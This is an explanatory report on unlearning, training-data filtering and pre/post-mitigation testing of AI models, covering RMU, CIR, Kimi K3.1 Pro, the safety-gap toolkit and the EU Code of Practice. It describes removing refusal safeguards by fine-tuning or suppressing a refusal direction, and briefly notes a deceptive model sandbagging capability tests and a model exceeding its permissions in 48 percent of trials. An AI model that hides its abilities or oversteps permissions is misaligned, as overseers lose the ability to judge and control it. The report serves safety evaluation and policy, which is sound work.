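RMU lowered the MMLU average only slightly, but it caused large losses in neighbouring subjects. Yi-34B's score fell from 88.9 to 84.0 percent in college biology, but from 57.2 to 22.3 percent in virology and from 84.0 to 46.0 percent in computer security. Doctors and system administrators need much of the knowledge that RMU removed in those last two subjects. The researchers didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh such losses.

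### Is the knowledge gone?

Early tests were encouraging. Linear probes trained on the unlearned models' activations recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But the search used only one prompt per subject, and Li and colleagues conceded that a method that alters three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

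Later studies recovered much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy before unlearning for every method they tested, including RMU.

A low score on the benchmark can also mislead. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a model answered "A" on 62 percent of questions after RMU, up from 25 percent. A model that keeps choosing the same letter will score close to chance whatever it has learned. The form of the test also affects results for other methods. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested RMU and a competing method, NPO, on three kinds of task built from WMDP. RMU reduced the success rate on all three, while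 NPO reduced it when the model had to choose an answer but increased it when the model had to generate one. RMU has remained a standard for comparison, and *KUDA* (2026), which proposes a newer method, still treats it as the state of the art.

Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models. The provider can apply it just before putting a model online, even after a customer has fine-tuned that model through the provider's service. A successful jailbreak should then yield nothing useful. Vetted virologists and security professionals could still use the original version.

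For open-weight models, Dombrowski and her coauthors claimed only that unlearning makes the model harder to misuse as downloaded. They wrote that it does not address relearning, and in their test further training restored the lost performance in cybersecurity. The later recoveries show that RMU does not erase knowledge, but the team never presented it as a lasting safeguard for weights that anyone can alter.

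### A more selective way to unlearn

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. When they made a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, the same update also weakened its memory that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84 percent as strongly. The model uses most of what it computes for one fact for many others too. Unlearning damages these shared representations, and further training on related text repairs them, which restores the supposedly forgotten fact. The large losses in virology and computer security after RMU fit this explanation.

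Their method, CIR, is meant to leave the shared part unchanged. A training update to a layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients arriving at its output. CIR uses principal component analysis to find directions that are common across many texts, and removes them from both the activations and the gradients before computing the update. This makes the update more specific to the targeted fact. Representation engineering uses the same projection to remove a concept from a model's activations, but here it protects general knowledge from the unlearning.

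Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B and stopped once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent. They allowed the competing methods a rise of 3 percent, because those methods achieved almost nothing under the stricter limit. The reduction in accuracy that remained after retraining was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best competing method for biology, and 30 times as large for cybersecurity.

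Such ratios are easy to overrate because they grow large when a competitor's lasting reduction is small. A reduction of 40 points, for example, is 80 times as large as one of half a point. After retraining, a simpler version of CIR that did no training on harmless text still scored well above chance, with 51 percent in biology and 41 percent in cybersecurity, though the full version did better. The competitors did not include RMU, and the final comparison covered only 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. Protection against real attacks would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and Sondej and Yang say that the texts needed for this don't yet exist and would be risky to publish.

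### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says developers have moved towards data filtering because safety fine-tuning is fragile. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading laboratories now do some basic filtering. Li and colleagues had been sceptical of filtering because an attacker could restore the missing information by fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard it is to restore that information.

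They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents containing two or more terms from a keyword list compiled from the biology papers that accompany WMDP. The stronger filter discarded every flagged document, 8 to 9 percent of the total. The weaker filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

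O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. In a second test, they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The last column averages four general tests, and all figures are percentages.

| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | General ability |
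|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Stronger filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models performed at about the level of chance, and their general ability hardly changed. They also resisted learning the missing material when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with safeguards added after training, which typically fail within a few hundred steps.

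This is much stronger evidence of durability than there was for RMU, but the authors concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. The authors expect attackers to find it harder to obtain good training material than to run more steps.

Even more thorough filtering won't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well, so a model with web search could look up what it had never learned. Circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text much as RMU does, made the filtered models resist this too. No combination of defenses withstood retraining and supplied text together.

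The experiments cover small models and one subject, and filtering may work better on that subject than on others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defensive security, and whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

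### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, after removing cyberattack material from its training. The release gave a first indication of how much such removal reduces a model's hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, so removing the material eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement.

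Moonshot did not set out to teach the model to hack. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security content in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. But finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing and repairing them, so a model that becomes a better programmer probably becomes a better hacker even without attack material.

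The timing of the filtering may also explain part of the result. The Kimi blog announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so filtering the later training data could not undo what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Moonshot's figures show that late filtering left most of the hacking ability in place, but they don't show how well filtering from the start would work against hacking.

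Moonshot's stated goal was also modest. The company aims not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, which K3.1 Pro would have exceeded without the cuts.

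## How much danger safeguards hide in open and closed models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo its refusal training, so tests of the released model can greatly understate how much it could help an attacker. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for two families of open-weight models and published software that lets developers run the same tests before release.

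### Defining the safety gap

The most direct test would put realistic dangerous requests to a model and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could help attackers. They therefore measure two things separately and multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge test × compliance rate

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with safeguards

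Accuracy is the share of WMDP's multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. The software takes the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so even a model that would refuse to answer gets a score. The compliance rate is the share of open-ended dangerous requests that the model answers. The team used another language model to write 1,111 such requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated grader checks whether each response complies. A model that refuses every request has an effective dangerous capability of zero, whatever its accuracy.

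The team removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning or by suppressing the model's internal signal for refusal, which is a direction in its activations.

### Results for Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5

On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy rises from about 55 percent for the Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters to about 85 percent for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changes accuracy, so refusal training had hidden the models' knowledge without reducing it. Most of the original models answer fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous biology requests, while some of those with safeguards removed answer 95 percent or more.

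As an illustration, assume that compliance is 5 percent with safeguards and 95 percent without them at both sizes:

1B: 0.55 × 0.95 − 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.50

405B: 0.85 × 0.95 − 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.77

The larger model has the larger gap here only because it knows more. The measured gaps after fine-tuning are smaller, since the fine-tuned models still refused some requests. The following gaps are calculated from the biology results that Dombrowski and colleagues published:

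| Llama-3 model | Accuracy | Compliance with safeguards | Compliance after fine-tuning | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. The 70B model is an exception, with a smaller gap than the 8B model because its safeguards were weaker to begin with. Without safeguards, it is the more dangerous of the two, with an effective dangerous capability of 0.64 compared with 0.53 for the 8B model.

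The Qwen-2.5 results show the same problem more clearly. The 1.5B model already complied with 75 percent of the dangerous biology requests, so fine-tuning opened a gap of only 0.03. The 72B model initially complied with 21 percent and had a gap of 0.60. More than half of the increase in the gap comes from the larger model's better refusals, and the rest comes from its greater capability once those refusals are removed. A developer could therefore shrink the gap by making refusals worse. Effective dangerous capability after the safeguards are removed is a more useful measure for deciding whether to release a model openly, and it rises with every step in size in the Llama results.

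### Weaknesses of the measure

A model that only guesses scores 25 percent, so its effective dangerous capability would be 0.24 at 95 percent compliance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer is correct 46 percent of the time. A model that did this would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.44, close to the 1B model's 0.52 without safeguards in the illustration.

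One could correct for guessing by rescaling accuracy so that 25 percent counts as zero and 100 percent as one. The gaps in the illustration would then be 0.36 and 0.72. Both are lower than before, but the larger model's gap is now twice the smaller one's, up from about one and a half times.

A harder problem is that a model can do well on WMDP's harmless quiz questions without being able to give an attacker real help. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overestimates the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The measure also multiplies a model's average compliance by its average quiz score, and these come from different sets of questions. If a model complied mainly with requests it couldn't answer well, the product would be too high.

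Multiple-choice accuracy also does not reflect damage to a model's writing. The team had a second model rate answers to harmless trivia questions. After fine-tuning, the share of good answers fell from 80 to 58 percent for the 1B model, but only from 97 to 92 percent for the 405B model. The models' WMDP scores did not change, so multiple-choice accuracy probably overstates the abilities of small fine-tuned models most.

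The authors studied only two model families, too few to show that the trend with size is general. Neither family has tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive further training. The gap for models with such safeguards is unknown, although the authors cite later work that found these safeguards relatively brittle. Both families date from 2024 and are well behind current open-weight models, so the results are better evidence of how refusal training works than of how dangerous open models are today.

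### Why developers should test both versions

Four months before the toolkit, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that every leading developer should test its models with and without safeguards. A pre-mitigation evaluation uses a version that refuses nothing. Developers often train usefulness and refusal together, so they may have to build this "helpful-only" version specially. A post-mitigation evaluation uses the version that customers get, including any input and output filters.

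The first kind of test estimates what attackers could do if they got past the safeguards by jailbreaking the model, by fine-tuning it through the provider's service or by stealing its weights. The second kind checks how well the safeguards hold. Bowen and colleagues distinguish four combinations of results:

| Dangerous capability | Refusals | Open release | Access through a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
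| No | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| No | Weak | May be safe | May be safe, but later models need better safeguards |
| Yes | Strong | Unsafe | May be safe with restrictions and well-protected weights |
| Yes | Weak | Unsafe | Unsafe until the safeguards improve |

Good refusals can make it acceptable to offer a model through a provider, who keeps the weights and can monitor or block users, but they don't make an open release acceptable, because users can remove them. Letting customers fine-tune a closed model weakens the provider's advantage. Bowen and colleagues want providers of dangerous models to have highly reliable safeguards before they offer fine-tuning.

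Bowen and colleagues argue that testing both a model's refusals and its hidden capabilities helps developers plan, even if reliable refusals or a lack of dangerous capabilities would be enough to show that the model is safe. If a harmless model has weak refusals, its developer knows to improve them before the next, more capable model. When refusals are strong, knowing what the model could do without them helps the developer decide how heavily to guard the weights.

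This answer is most convincing for models with strong refusals, because nobody can test every jailbreak that attackers will find later. It is less convincing for models that really lack the capability, where it gives the developer a reason to test refusals but not to delay the release.

The scheme deals with people who misuse a model, not with a model that pursues its own aims. Bowen and colleagues accept that capability tests may reveal little about a deceptive model. Such a model might deliberately do badly on the test and so end up in the wrong row of the table. They call for separate tests of whether a model's aims match its developers'.

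### A case study from early 2025

Bowen and colleagues applied the scheme to four closed models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, but the models almost never refused WMDP's chemistry questions. The team therefore used accuracy on these questions as a lower bound on what the models could do without safeguards.

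To measure compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the chemistry questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about 50 percent of them, and o1, Claude and Gemini with 10 to 15 percent. GPT-4o and o1 were 70 to 75 percent accurate, Claude 55 percent and Gemini 45 percent.

Whether a model is safe to release depends on what accuracy is considered acceptable. If anything above 60 percent is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release, and o1 may be suitable for access through OpenAI but not for open release. Claude and Gemini might be safe even as open-weight models. If the limit is 80 percent, all four might be safe to release, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are a warning about its successors. The study doesn't link either limit to a real ability to cause harm, and the authors present the numbers only as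 an illustration.

The sample is also too small to rank the three more cautious models, though GPT-4o's compliance rate was clearly higher than theirs. Five compliant answers out of 39 would be consistent with a true rate between about 6 and 27 percent.

Critics object that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or tools might bring out more. Bowen and colleagues agree and recommend that policymakers leave a margin of safety. They add that this uncertainty makes it more important to test without safeguards, because refusals would hide still more of the model's ability. But they don't say how large the margin should be. In their own example, a 20-point margin would lower the limit from 80 percent to 60 and change the result for two of the models.

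### The recommendations and the EU's Code of Practice

In early 2025, few developers reported test results both with and without safeguards. According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI did so in some detail for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for dangerous capabilities but did not define how often it refused or report how well the safeguards worked. Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, although customers could fine-tune it on any data. Meta summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one sentence, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its V3 model. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the versions with safeguards.

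Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers test a model's dangerous capabilities without safeguards, its refusals with safeguards, and how easily someone can get around the safeguards. They say developers should at least tell the public whether a model has crossed set capability thresholds, and should give the details in confidence to government bodies such as AI safety institutes. They also recommend that governments require access to the model versions without safeguards, so that their own experts can check the developers' claims.

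If developers build a version of a model that refuses nothing, someone could steal or misuse it. Bowen and colleagues think that strict security and limited access can manage this risk. This is reasonable for closed models, whose developers already have to protect weights that a thief could fine-tune. Once an open-weight model is released, building such a version adds little risk, because outsiders can make one themselves.

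The European Union has adopted much of this. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The second draft of the Code required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues welcomed the requirement but warned that later drafts might omit it.

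The final text keeps the comparison but words it differently. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the Code must compare the risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited". Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, and the listed methods include fine-tuning. Developers' elicitation must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. This is close to a pre-mitigation evaluation but stricter in one respect, because a model that stops refusing may still not show everything it can do.

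Signatories must also give their evaluators, including outside ones, adequate access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The clause does not require developers to build a helpful-only version if they don't have one, although Bowen and colleagues had wanted them to.

The Code also requires safeguards robust enough for the way a developer releases the model, including against fine-tuning attacks. This is a demanding standard for an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities. None of the Llama-3 or Qwen-2.5 models would have met it with refusal training alone, though some might have been acceptable because their capabilities were low.

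The full results go to a government body, the European Commission's AI Office, as Bowen and colleagues had proposed. The public gets at most a summary, from which developers may remove sensitive details, so outsiders may be unable to tell how thorough the comparison was. The AI Office has some power to check this. EU rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of their turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

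### What developers reported in 2026

Testing without safeguards has become more common among the leading closed developers. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model in their system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. This arrangement matches the third row of Bowen and colleagues' table, in which a dangerous model may be safe to offer through a provider with restrictions.

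The card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, also covers both how the model handles harmful requests and how Anthropic tested a helpful-only version in its evaluation of influence campaigns. On biology, the evaluators broadly agreed that Mythos 5.1 can do most steps of dangerous work but leaves narrow gaps, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card published on the forum LessWrong. Some rated it as a knowledgeable specialist, but none rated it as a world-leading expert. These ratings are a closer measure of real assistance than a quiz score, but they depend on the evaluators' judgement and can't be multiplied by a compliance rate.

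OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company's highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra's assessed abilities in nearly the same terms, and adds that stronger safeguards stop ordinary users from getting such attacks just by asking. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model responds more safely to difficult harmful requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones.

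OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Because these are two different models, the difference isn't a safety gap, which compares one model with and without its safeguards. The test also concerns a model overstepping its instructions, which is a different problem from a person misusing it.

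Outside testers also received early checkpoints and final candidates of GPT-5 Thinking from OpenAI before its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The institute's overview of such access also lists a helpful-only or base version with no filters. Less than a year earlier, Bowen and colleagues had found that outside evaluators rarely had such access.

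In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that the open-weight developers Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Moonshot went further in one respect by comparing versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without cyberattack material. Filtering out that material targets what the model can do, and safeguards of that kind matter most once the weights are public. But the comparison measures only the effect of the filtering, not how much dangerous capability the model's refusals hide. In November 2026, FAR.AI reported that those refusals were easy to bypass in all the areas of harm it tested.
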